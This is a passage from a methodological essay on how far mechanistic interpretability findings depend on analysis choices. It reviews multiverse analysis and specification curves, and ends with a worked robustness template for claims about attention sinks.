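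Two definitions can disagree because one relies on an invalid measure. Bayram's low-compute score is an example, because it apparently missed many of Mistral-7B's retrieval heads. Wimsatt argues that such mismatches are useful because they reveal the biases of the instruments. Bayram's score is computed only where the answer begins, so it would miss heads that start copying a token or two later. Scoring heads at each answer token separately would show whether Mistral-7B has many of these.

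Two definitions can disagree because they measure different properties under the same name, and both measures may be good. For example, the token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy were both called in-context learning. More data won't resolve this kind of disagreement, but giving each property its own name will.

If two scores rank heads similarly but produce different lists, the cut-off is the likely cause, because no sharp boundary separates the heads on a list from those just below it. The contrastive and query-focused scores fit this explanation, since their top-32 lists agreed far better than their top-8 lists. Such a disagreement makes any exact count of retrieval heads unreliable, but higher-scoring heads may still matter more.

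To test whether a finding depends on conditions, a researcher can keep the definition fixed and change the inputs, then keep the inputs fixed and change the definition. Two papers could use the same formula for sinks in Mistral-7B and still disagree if only one of them began its prompts with the beginning-of-sequence token. If every change of conditions produces a different group of components, there is little reason to believe in a general kind.

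A result that appears under only some conditions can still be real. Wimsatt describes how scientists combined satellite images of Mars to remove random noise. The procedure also removed Deimos, a moon of Mars, because it was in a different place in each image. The scientists recovered the moon by adjusting the procedure, but only because they already knew it was there. Averaging over definitions could similarly erase an attention sink that lasts for only two layers.

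Several explanations can apply at once. Among language-specific neurons, those that both rules selected had the most specific effect. Those that only the overlap rule selected came second, and those that only LAPE selected had a much less specific effect. The gradual decline suggests a blurred boundary, and the large gap between the last two groups suggests that LAPE is also the less specific rule.

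### When different components support the same claim

Sometimes two rules select mostly different components and still support the same general claim. In Qwen2.5-7B, Bayram's two scores selected mostly different retrieval heads, but under both scores the retrieval heads had smaller query weights than other heads. This could be strong support for the claim, since it held even when most of the selected heads changed, or it could mean that the claim isn't about retrieval heads at all.

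The heads that appear on both lists, 36% of each, could produce the whole result. If these shared heads had query weights about 1.6 standard deviations below average and the rest had average weights, each list would show a difference of about −0.58, which is what Bayram found with the first score. The claim would then be true only of the shared heads. If the heads unique to each list also showed the difference, the claim would apply to a wider group than either rule finds, and the disagreement between the lists would strengthen it.

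Alternatively, both rules may select for some other property. Bayram compared heads within layers, so depth is unlikely to explain the result in Qwen. But both scores favour heads with sharply focused attention, and such heads might have small query weights whatever they attend to. A good control group would be heads from the same layers that focus just as sharply on irrelevant tokens. If those heads also had small query weights, the finding would apply to sharply focused heads in general.

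Hu and colleagues suggest that the stable structure may be at another level than the chosen components, so they advise researchers to treat the choice of component as a hypothesis. Their examples include algorithms that stay the same while the heads carrying them out change, and SAE subspaces that reappear when individual features don't. Wimsatt likewise describes systems that are clearly real as wholes even though different criteria divide them into very different parts. In these cases, agreement between definitions supports a claim about the algorithm or subspace, and a paper should drop its claim about particular heads or features.

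A sufficiently general description stays true however the components change. "The model finds relevant text and uses it", for example, is true of every model that passes the needle test. A broader claim must therefore be specific enough to be false of some models. Makou and colleagues met this standard by training small models to follow two different rules and showing that their method could tell the rules apart. A broader claim is also less useful for some purposes, such as editing or removing the mechanism, which still requires a list of components.

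### Definitions for a purpose and real parts

So far, disagreement has looked like a problem to solve. Pluralists argue that it often isn't one, because people choose definitions for different purposes. Levins gives an early example from measuring niche breadth, the range of habitats or resources a species uses. If $p_i$ is the share of the species found in habitat $i$, two reasonable measures of the breadth $B$ are

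$$\log B = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{B} = \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

Both measures of niche breadth give $B = N$ for a species spread evenly over $N$ habitats, but they treat rare habitats differently. Among the fruit flies that Levins studied in Puerto Rico, *Drosophila melanogaster* had a broader niche than another species by the first measure (14.4 against 13.9) and a narrower one by the second (10.5 against 12.0). Levins thought that no fact could settle which measure was right, in the way that facts could settle a choice between two proposed structures of haemoglobin. He recommended reporting both.

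The best dictionary of features may be different for compression, monitoring and explanation. For compressing activations, a single feature for "blue square" is better than separate features for "blue" and "square" if the two usually occur together. For monitoring, a feature should be active on dangerous requests and inactive on harmless ones. Whether the model uses the feature matters little for monitoring but is central to explanation.

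Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, defend a stricter standard. They count an explanation as mechanistic only if it refers to real entities within the model, among other conditions. They cite two studies that proposed incompatible mechanisms for how the same model performs the same algorithmic task, both apparently valid. Allowing different explanations for different purposes doesn't resolve this conflict, because contradictory accounts of one computation can't both be true. Two measures of niche breadth, by contrast, can coexist because they answer slightly different questions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value practical usefulness as a sign that an explanation is true, not as a replacement for truth.

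Joshi and colleagues take a position in between. They argue that evidence narrows the possibilities to a set of explanations that the available methods can't tell apart, and that it shows what those methods can reliably recover, not which entities exist. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that just one is magnetised. Two methods can therefore find different structure in a network without either being wrong.

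How much realism to demand also depends on the component. An attention head is a real part of the network however anyone scores it, but it is an open question whether retrieval heads form a real kind. With an SAE feature, it is unclear even whether the feature itself is a real part of the network. Wimsatt's criterion is useful in both cases because it comes in degrees. The more independent ways we have to detect something, the more reason we have to think it is real.

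The realist standard seems right for claims about how a model produces its behaviour, but unnecessary for compression or monitoring. A definition that works for one purpose still needs new evidence before researchers use it for another. For example, a monitor may depend on a feature that only accompanies dangerous requests in the test data, and could then fail on requests phrased in a new way. Removing the feature would show whether the model relies on it, and testing the monitor on new kinds of request would show whether it still works.

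## Multiverse analysis: the method, its results and its critics

Comparing two definitions shows the effect of changing one choice, but most studies involve many choices. Multiverse analysis repeats a study under every reasonable combination of these choices and reports all the results. The method comes from psychology, so most of the examples below are about people, but researchers have much the same freedom when they choose a rule for identifying attention heads.

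### The garden of forking paths

Simmons et al. (2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices open to anyone who analyses data, such as which participants to exclude. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that Simmons et al. wanted authors to disclose these choices. If there is no real effect, one test has a 5% chance of a significant result, but ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one. Ten analyses of the same data overlap, so the chance is lower, but a researcher who reports only the best one will still find too many effects.

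Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem arises even when a researcher runs only one test. Suppose someone expects a course to improve memory, notices that the older participants improved most, and tests only them. If the younger participants had improved most, the researcher would have tested those instead. The usual p-value is calculated as if the researcher would have run the same test on any data, so it understates the probability of getting such a result by chance.

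Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, prevents this. But as Steegen et al. (2016) point out, a preregistered analysis is still only one of many reasonable ones, and readers can't tell whether the others would lead to the same conclusion.

### The procedure

Steegen et al. introduced multiverse analysis by reanalysing a survey of 275 women by Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013). The original study reported that, at the fertile time of their cycle, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. first listed the choices in preparing the data, then the reasonable options for each. Where possible, they took the options from other papers by Durante and collaborators.

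| Choice | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as high or low fertility | 5 |
| How to estimate the start of the next period | 2 |
| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and how to identify them | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates | 2 |

These options make 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Steegen et al. dropped 60 as inconsistent, such as those that used a woman's own estimate of her cycle length for one choice and a calculated length for another. They ran the original test on the remaining 120 versions of the data and plotted all the p-values. The result was significant in only 7 of the 120 (6%).

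Durante and co-workers ran a second study, with 502 women. The effect on religiosity was significant in 42% of the 210 possible combinations, and the effects on social attitudes, voting and donations were each significant in between 46% and 57%. Steegen et al. concluded that the first result was too fragile to take seriously and that the others depended on which options one finds most convincing.

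The analysis also showed how to improve the research. Much of the variation came from how researchers classified women who gave an ambiguous answer in the questionnaire, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could describe a single woman or one in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed that choice and reduced the 120 combinations to 40.

### Why it isn't enough to change one choice at a time

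Many papers include a sensitivity check, which changes one choice in the original analysis at a time. This can be misleading, as the p-values that Steegen et al. published for religiosity in the second study show. Of the ten analyses that differ from the original in exactly one choice, nine still give a significant result. A sensitivity check would have made the finding look robust, although it is not significant in 58% of the full set of analyses.

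The table shows three of the changes and all their combinations. In the new fertility groups, every day outside the fertile window counts as low fertility. In the new relationship groups, women who gave the ambiguous answer count as "in a relationship" instead of "single".

| Fertility groups | Relationship groups | p, all women | p, unsure women excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.004 | 0.01 |
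| Original | New | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| New | Original | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| New | New | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Each change alone leaves p at 0.02 or below, but all three together raise it to 0.24. This is partly because each change weakens the result a little and these effects add up. Excluding women also leaves less data, which tends to raise p even if the effect is real.

Choices can also interact, meaning the effect of one depends on another. Suppose a researcher estimates how much private schooling raises later income and controls for the parents' income and education, which are closely related. The figures here are invented.

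| | Controls for parents' education | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls for parents' income** | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| **Doesn't** | 2.2 | 5.0 |

Dropping either control barely changes the estimate because the other adjusts for most of the same things. Only dropping both shows how much the estimate depends on them, just as removing one of two redundant attention heads can hide the importance of both. With nine choices of two options each, changing one choice at a time from a baseline covers 10 of the 512 combinations.

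### Specification curves

Simonsohn et al. (2020) developed a related method, the specification curve. A specification is one complete set of choices. The researcher runs every specification, sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and plots them as a curve. A grid below the curve marks which options produced each estimate. If all the negative estimates come from the same outlier rule, for instance, the marks for that rule cluster at the left.

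The method also includes a joint test of all the specifications. Researchers can't just compare the share of significant specifications with 5%, because the specifications all use the same data and their results tend to be correlated. *Boba* (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020) describes a test that randomly shuffles the variable of interest, reruns every specification on the shuffled data, and repeats this many times. In a study of whether hurricanes with feminine names do more harm, shuffling would reassign the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between name and harm. According to *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the method, the test compares results from the real data with those from the shuffled data by median effect, share of significant results or average z-value.

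Suppose 60 of 200 specifications are significant in the real data, and 80 of 1,000 shuffles produce at least 60 significant specifications. The joint p-value is then about 0.08, which is not significant at the 0.05 level. Even a significant joint test rejects only the hypothesis that the effect is zero in every specification, so it doesn't show that the effect is present in all of them or in the one the researcher cares about most.

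### Results from many analysts and many pipelines

Researchers can also explore the choices by giving the same data to many teams. Silberzahn et al. (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. According to Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds. In Breznau et al. (2022), 73 teams tested one hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect. The choices the organisers identified explained 2.6% of the variation, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

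Interactions between decisions may account for some of that. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Saltelli et al. reanalysed the data from Breznau et al. and attributed most of the variation to such interactions. In the football study, some of the teams had in effect answered different questions. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) cites a reanalysis by Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), which found much less variation among the analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity.

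One of the most extreme results comes from software engineering. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reanalysed a paper Cassee had co-written on how automated testing and building of code affects code review. The original paper compared the trend before each project adopted the automation with the trend afterwards. Researchers who use this method must decide, among other things, how long a period to study and whether to leave out the weeks around the change. Of 14 earlier software studies that Cassee and Feldt list, six left out some of that time and eight didn't report doing so.

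The multiverse analysis varied nine such decisions and ran all 3,072 resulting pipelines. Only 6 (0.2%) reproduced the published results, and each of the nine decisions could change the outcome. This is strong evidence that the full set of findings was fragile, but it may be weaker evidence about each finding separately. The paper tested four hypotheses, and if a pipeline has to match all four results, a low rate is easy to get. Four results that each held independently in 20% of pipelines would all hold in only 0.16%.

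Some findings hold up under multiverse analysis. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that found more news coverage of China in countries that trade more with it. They varied six decisions, including the search terms and the statistical model, and all 144 combinations gave a positive estimate, although some intervals included zero. Multiverse analysis can also support a negative conclusion. In 2017, Rohrer and colleagues used a specification curve to argue that birth order has little effect on personality. For almost all the traits they studied, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference.

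### A multiverse of latent representations

Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, proposed using the method in machine learning, where a reported improvement may come from a lucky training setting. They suggested reporting results for all reasonable settings. Early applications compared models' performance, while Wayland, Coupette and Rieck (2024) compared their internal representations in *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations*.

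Wayland and colleagues' multiverse consists of trained models that differ in architecture, training settings, random seed or data. Each model turns the same inputs into a cloud of points, its latent space. The researchers project each cloud to fewer dimensions and use a method from topology to summarise its clusters, loops and holes at every scale. These summaries don't change when the cloud rotates, so two models don't count as different just because they use different axes.

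To measure the influence of one choice, the analysis groups models that are identical except for that choice, calculates the variance within each group, averages the variances and takes the square root. In one example, a network designed to represent the position and colour of simple shapes separately does so only with the right learning rate and normalisation setting.

Wayland and colleagues argue that if models perform equally well with very different latent spaces, researchers can't use those spaces to understand the models. This argument seems too strong for claims about a single trained network, which has only one latent space to explain, but it is right for claims about how such networks solve a task in general. Their measure may also miss differences that matter for interpretation, because it compares the overall shapes of the clouds, not where each input lies. Two models could therefore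 get the same summary while grouping the inputs differently. The variance also uses only the size of each summary, and summaries of equal size can describe different shapes.

### Whether the options are equally good

The most serious objection is that a multiverse can mix sound analyses with unsound ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) say that options belong in the same multiverse only if there is good reason to treat them as interchangeable. Short and colleagues summarise three ways options can fail this test: they may measure different things, estimate different effects, or estimate the same effect with different precision. Del Giudice and Gangestad would include equivalent options, exclude clearly inferior ones, and treat uncertain cases separately. In one of their simulated examples, about 99% of the specifications in a mechanically generated multiverse were not equivalent ways of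 answering the question.

*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) shows how pooling can hide a sound result. The question is whether joining a union raises wages, and the dispute is over whether to control for occupation. If occupation affects both who joins a union and what they earn, the analysis should control for it. But if unions raise wages partly by helping people into better-paid occupations, controlling for occupation removes part of the effect.

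A conventional multiverse includes the estimates with and without this control and summarises them together. One common summary is the robustness ratio,

$$\frac{\bar{\tau}}{\sqrt{\overline{SE^2} + SD_{\text{model}}^2}},$$

where $\bar{\tau}$ is the average estimate, $\overline{SE^2}$ is the average squared standard error, and $SD_{\text{model}}$ is the standard deviation of the estimates across specifications. Researchers usually want a ratio of at least 2. The union estimates have a ratio of 1.05, and one in five is negative, so the effect looks fragile.

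Okubo instead drew seven causal graphs, diagrams of which variables might affect which, and ran only the specifications each graph justifies. Under six of the graphs, union membership had a significant positive effect on wages. Under the seventh, occupation is both a cause and a result of union membership, and no set of controls in the data can isolate the effect. The conclusion therefore depends on the list of graphs, but it is much more informative than the pooled ratio.

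The same method gave different results in two other cases. For the hurricanes, the effect was weak under every graph, so pooling did not explain the weak result. For a job-training programme, the estimates ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700. The negative estimates came from specifications that left out participants' earlier earnings, and Okubo found no good reason to leave them out. With earlier earnings included, the estimated gain was about $1,000 or a little more. Pooling can also make a result look more robust than it is. In Okubo's simulations, a finding counted as robust by the usual summaries even though the effects under the competing graphs differed by a factor of five.

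Researchers still disagree about how strictly to screen specifications. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) ran 3.6 billion estimates on four topics in political science and found that even the direction of many effects was uncertain. Auspurg (2025) set rules for which models were justified, and only 1,152 of the 92,160 models in one application met them. Ganslmeier and Vlandas replied that "what counts as justified is itself heavily contested". Okubo's approach seems the best way to resolve this dispute, because it lets each side state its assumptions and see what follows from them.

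### Why the share of agreeing specifications isn't a probability

The share of specifications that support a claim depends on how many versions of each option the researcher includes, so 80% support does not mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true. Rohrer and colleagues cite Hall et al. (2022), who call this misreading the "illusion of probability". Suppose a choice has two options and only one supports the claim, so the share is 50%. If the researcher splits the supporting option into three nearly identical versions, the share rises to 75% without any new evidence. Short and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how similar the processed data sets are, since agreement between near-copies is weak evidence.

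Hall et al. prefer to treat every result in the multiverse as possible, however rarely it occurs. This avoids false precision, but it makes the conclusion depend on the least convincing specification. The approach works only if each specification would be acceptable as a paper's only analysis.

### Who chooses the list

Researchers who run a multiverse analysis still choose which analyses to include. Orben and Przybylski (2019) used specification curves on three data sets and concluded that digital technology has only a small association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge et al. (2022) built their own curve from the same data sets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and girls' well-being. Rohrer and colleagues note that the two teams disagreed partly because they asked different questions, since Twenge et al. looked at a particular group and a particular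 kind of technology.

Steegen et al. accept that the list of options is subjective but consider a single arbitrary analysis much more misleading. Preregistering the list makes it harder to drop inconvenient options later, and a review of earlier papers or a panel of experts can suggest options the researcher overlooked, but none of these makes the list complete. Rohrer and colleagues, including one of the method's inventors, now recommend multiverse analysis mainly for criticism and reflection and warn against relying on it to settle a question. That is good advice when the options reflect different questions, but when everyone agrees on the question and the options, a result that holds under all of them supports the claim.

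### Which decision matters most

Researchers often want to know which choice causes most of the variation. A common approach is to fit a statistical model that predicts each result from the choices behind it. Rewolinski and colleagues found that such models often fit poorly, in which case their estimates of importance aren't reliable. Their alternative, DECIDE, uses the results directly. Like Wayland and colleagues' measure, it compares specifications that differ in only one decision:

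$$\text{importance}(i) = \Lambda_{b}\Big(\Phi\big(\{f(j,b)\}_{j}\big)\Big).$$

Here $f(j,b)$ is the result with option $j$ for decision $i$ and options $b$ for all the others. $\Phi$ measures the spread of the results across the options for decision $i$, for example by their range. $\Lambda$ summarises these spreads over all settings of the other decisions, for example by their mean or maximum.

In the schooling example, dropping the control for parents' income changes the estimate by 0.2 if the control for education is present and by 2.7 if it isn't. The mean change is 1.45 and the maximum is 2.7, whereas a one-at-a-time check would find only the change of 0.2. The maximum helps identify decisions that usually matter little but occasionally change the estimate a lot. The scores depend on the list of options, because adding an extreme option makes its decision look more important. They also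 don't show which option is right.

### AI agents that build and run multiverses

The amount of work required used to be a major obstacle. Gao and Xiao (2026) report in *When AI Analysts Disagree* that one study of 164 finance teams took the equivalent of 27 years of work. They gave a similar task to 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each agent tested six hypotheses about a decade of stock-market data. In total, this cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

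The agents disagreed for much the same reasons as human analysts, although they tried a narrower range of methods. For the change in trading volume, the middle half of their estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. The choice between measuring volume in dollars or in shares explained 95% of the variance, and among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Dollar volume rises with the share price even if the number of shares traded doesn't, so most of this disagreement was about what to measure.

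Written reviews by other AI agents hardly reduced the spread. Showing the AI analysts the five top-rated reports reduced it, but mainly because they copied those reports. Agreement between AI analysts can come from imitation and shared preferences, so it is weak evidence that an answer is right.

Gao and Xiao then built a system that divides the work among four agents. The first lists the choices in a published paper, the second rejects invalid options before anyone sees a result, the third runs the remaining specifications, and the fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten papers from a management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars each, and reproduced all the original estimates. In eight of the papers, at least 70% of the valid specifications gave an effect in the published direction. Only two papers had a significant effect in that direction in more than half of their valid specifications.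 For papers with two results, these counts use the better one.

These figures depend on the validating agent's judgement. In three papers it rejected the option that produced the headline result, and it often required stricter significance tests than the original papers used. A low survival rate is therefore a reason for experts to examine the disputed choice, but it doesn't refute the paper.

Agents may also help find choices that a fixed list omits. Balaji and colleagues describe a study by Bertran et al. (2026) in which about a third of 1,120 decisions recovered from AI analyses fell outside the researchers' prepared categories. Balaji and colleagues' own system, ForkSCOPE, instead builds its list from the analysts' code and reports. It can find decisions that appear in the code but not in the report, and it leaves people to judge which options are acceptable. It can't find options that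 no analyst tried, which matters if AI agents explore fewer methods than people do.

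## How a robustness report for a mechanistic claim would look

Multiverse analysis suits interpretability well because researchers can rerun the same network on the same prompts as often as they like, whereas a psychologist who wants to reword a question has to recruit new volunteers. Still, most interpretability papers test few of their own analysis choices.

### What papers report now

The usual check is a threshold sweep in an appendix. Kiya and colleagues, for example, repeated their sink experiments at four thresholds. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), a study of vision-language models, also has a sweep, which compares a cosine-similarity rule for finding sinks with a cut-off on attention. In models with full attention, the similarity rule selected every token above the attention cut-off, at all similarity thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9. In Gemma-4, it missed some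 at thresholds above 0.7, and most of the tokens it selected fell below the attention cut-off at every threshold. But the sweep varies only the similarity threshold and keeps the attention cut-off at 100 times an even share, which the paper calls arbitrary.

Other papers repeat training with new random seeds. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce splitting and absorption in SAEs, reports five training runs at one sparsity level in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. These repeats measure chance variation only at that setting.

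*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports an audit of ten well-known papers. Three had a partial sensitivity analysis and seven had none. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these numbers can't be generalised to the field. In a follow-up audit, none of 30 papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. That result is weak, because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't reveal such a section.

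### One full multiverse

As of December 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) appears to be the only published mechanistic study to have run a full multiverse analysis. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems reach decisions. The paper examines whether two competent analysts would write compatible versions of this documentation if both used circuit discovery.

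Mahale used the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small and varied seven decisions: the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted inputs, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from published code. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its location in the network and its size.

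The most common statement, that the circuit is widely distributed in early layers, came from 41% of the specifications. The second most common, that the circuit is sparse and in late layers, came from 28%. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. The table shows how often two specifications led to different statements. The last row is calculated from Mahale's results for each circuit size.

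| Pairs compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All | 73% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59% |
| Same circuit size, statement about location only | 27% |
| Same circuit size, up to 2,000 edges | about 45% |

The 73% overstates the disagreement about any one question. Two of the metrics measure different things. Comprehensiveness measures the harm from removing a circuit, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone, so a circuit can do well on one and badly on the other. Comprehensiveness also supplied 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%, because the size rule rejected most circuits under the other metrics. A third of the circuits had only ten edges. Few researchers would publish the smallest circuits as explanations, because they chose the correct name about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing between the two names.

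The 27% figure has the opposite problem, because over a third of the pool consists of circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which touch so much of the network that they all produced the same statement. Without them, circuits of equal size disagree about 45% of the time. Among circuits with 2,000 edges, which perform the task better than the smallest ones, the figure is 57%. Claims about where this circuit lies therefore seem to depend heavily on the method. Circuits of the same size were still more consistent than random ones, disagreeing 27% of the time compared with 42%, so discovery picks up some real structure. The study covers one task in one small model. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia 160M but has not yet run it.

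### A worked example with 96 specifications

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that "model A has stronger attention sinks than model B". The models and their results are invented for this example. The researcher lists five decisions that a reasonable colleague might make differently.

| Decision | Options | Reason for including them |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Attention to the first token, or to the most-attended token | Sinks are usually at the first position, but not always |
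| Threshold | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 | 0.3 is customary, but no theory favours it |
| Query range | All positions, or all after the first 16 | Early positions have few tokens to attend to |
| Summary over layers | Mean share of sink heads, highest share in any layer, or share of layers where most heads sink | Sink heads cluster in certain layers |
| Prompt | With or without a start token | Some models' sinks depend on it |

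These make 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 96 specifications. All use 512-token texts, so evenly spread attention can't pass even the lowest threshold. They also all average the attention each token receives over the same query positions. Otherwise the last token, which only the last position can attend to, could count as a sink just because that position attends to itself.

Model A has a higher share of sink heads in 84 specifications. The claim fails only in the 12 specifications that combine a threshold of 0.5 with no start token. The table shows the share of sink heads in the eight specifications that use the first-token score, all query positions and the mean over layers.

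| Threshold | A, start token | B, start token | A, no start token | B, no start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 80% | 78% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 71% | 64% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 60% | 37% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 47% | 6% | 11% |

Without a start token, A has more heads with moderate sinks and B has more heads with very strong ones. If both models had been below 1% in the bottom row, the failures would have meant only that hardly any heads pass the threshold. So it helps to report the size of each difference as well as its sign.

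The results support only a narrower version of the original claim: "On 512-token texts, more of A's heads than B's put over 20%, 30% or 40% of their attention on a sink, with or without a start token. At a 50% threshold, this is true only with a start token."

Changing one choice at a time would have missed the failures, which require two changes at once. Eight specifications differ in exactly one choice from the starting specification, which uses the usual threshold of 0.3 and a start token. All eight favour A.

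The agreement rate of 84 out of 96, or 87.5%, depends on which thresholds are included. Dropping 0.5 would raise it to 100%. Adding 0.6 and 0.7 would lower it to 75% if they behaved like 0.5.

The researcher also wants to know which decision matters most. Under Rewolinski and colleagues' measure, changing the threshold can reverse the result in half of the settings of the other decisions, and changing the start token can do so in a quarter. But the threshold has four options and the start token has only two, so the threshold has more chances to cause a reversal. When options are compared two at a time, both decisions score a quarter. Naming the combination that causes the failures is more informative than ranking the decisions.

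### Why massive activations need their own analysis

The size of each model's largest activation should not count as a 97th specification, even though sinks and massive activations usually occur at the same tokens. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) requires all specifications to refer to a common target quantity, or at least to comparable ones. The 96 specifications all measure how attention is distributed, whereas massive activations occur in the hidden states and can shrink about 40-fold with barely any change in the sink rate.

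Pooling massive activations with the 96 sink specifications would also hide the result if B, which has the weaker sinks, had the larger activations. A 97th specification would lower the agreement rate from 87.5% to 86.6%, and readers would probably take the disagreement for a minor exception instead of a separate finding. Most of the options in the sink specifications don't apply to massive activations, because a hidden-state value has no query range and no share of attention to compare with 0.3. Massive activations should have a separate claim with its own options, such as which layers to include and whether to divide by the median activation.

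Mean attention to the sink is a better candidate to report alongside the 96 results, because it measures the same property and needs no threshold.

### A template

The same structure works for other mechanistic claims.

| Part | Contents | In the sink example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence under test, and whether it concerns existence, number, location, function or a comparison | "A has stronger sinks than B", a comparison |
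| Construct | The property the scores should capture | Attention to a token out of proportion to its content |
| Decision table | Each decision, its options and the reasons for them | The five decisions above |
| Excluded options | What the researcher left out, and why | Very short texts, massive activations |
| Result curve | All results in order of size, with the options marked below | 96 differences between A and B |
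| Most influential decision | The choice or combination that changes the conclusion | Threshold 0.5 without a start token |
| Overlap of components | How far different rules select the same parts | Sink heads that both scores select |
| Causal check | An intervention, if the claim is about what the parts do | Block attention to the sink in both models and compare the damage |
| Final wording | The claim that the results support | The narrower claim above |

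The decision table helps when two papers disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed. If both studies had included decision tables, readers would have seen the difference in methods much sooner.

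The researcher should list the exclusions before seeing any results, because it is tempting to find faults afterwards in the options that give conflicting results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a practical way to do this. Its analysis plan went into a public repository before the main results existed, and every later change has its own dated entry.

The overlap between two rules can be misleading when one rule contains the other. For example, any head whose attention to the first token passes a threshold will also pass that threshold on attention to its most-attended token. If 600 heads pass the first rule and 640 pass the second, the overlap is 94%, but this is not agreement between two independent methods.

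The sink example needs a causal check only if the researcher claims that A relies on its sinks more than B does. For such claims, Lin and Liu recommend listing the assumptions, testing at least one, and explaining how the conclusion would change if it failed. One assumption here is that blocking a sink does harm because the sink is gone, not because the freed attention moves to other tokens. The researcher could test this by comparing several ways of redistributing that attention.

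### Sorting decisions by cost

The 96 specifications need only four batches of model runs, two for each model, with and without a start token. The other four decisions change only how the researcher summarises stored attention weights. Storage can be a problem with long texts. For a text of 4,096 tokens, a model with 1,024 heads computes about 8.6 billion attention weights, or 17 gigabytes at two bytes each. Storing only the average attention each token receives, for each head and query range, reduces this to about 8 million numbers, which are enough to compute all the specifications.

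Decisions about interventions take more compute, because each way of ablating a component and each way of corrupting the prompt needs a new run. A researcher who saves the outputs can still try several output measures afterwards. Similar reuse made Mahale's grid manageable, since each of the 1,320 discovery runs served 12 specifications, which combined four metrics with three size thresholds.

Decisions that require retraining take the most compute. With three dictionary sizes, three sparsity levels and five seeds, a researcher has to train 45 SAEs before scoring any features. This is easy for small networks. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained 36 small networks to solve physics equations, with several SAEs for each, in about three and a half hours on one graphics card. For a large language model, it makes sense to vary the sparsity level before adding more seeds, because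 sparsity made the bigger difference in the smaller dictionaries that Peng and colleagues tested. The sink example would also require retraining if A and B stood for two architectures instead of two particular networks, because each architecture would then need several training runs.

A good plan is to test every combination of the decisions that need little compute within each compute-heavy run, and to skip combinations only of the decisions that need a lot. Even then, the grid can become too large. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that choices of prompt, model, decoding, retries, parsing and metric multiply, so five options for each give 15,625 specifications.

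The researcher can then run a random sample of specifications. If 80% of 400 randomly chosen specifications agree, the share in the full grid is probably within 4 percentage points of that. But a sample can miss rare failures. A combination that covers 1% of the grid has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, and a 2% chance with 400. If the researcher is mainly worried about failures caused by pairs of choices, a designed sample is more efficient than a random one. In the sink example, as few as 12 specifications can include every pair of options, so at least one would combine a threshold of 0.5 with no start token. Such a small design could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular choices are combined.

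### What a multiverse can't catch

Even if all 96 specifications give the same result, the claim could still be wrong because the effect is negligible, a shared artefact produces it, or it doesn't extend to new cases. Three other approaches from 2026 address these problems.

A multiverse analysis could show that an explanation is stable under many analyses without showing whether it is accurate enough. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set numerical standards for a complete explanation before analysing the results. Its main subject was a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. One standard required the model's outputs to diverge from those of an explicit algorithm by less than 0.0001. The divergence was 0.000174, which McCann reported as a near miss at 1.74 times the limit. The other standards covered the weights and the predicted effects of patching and ablation.

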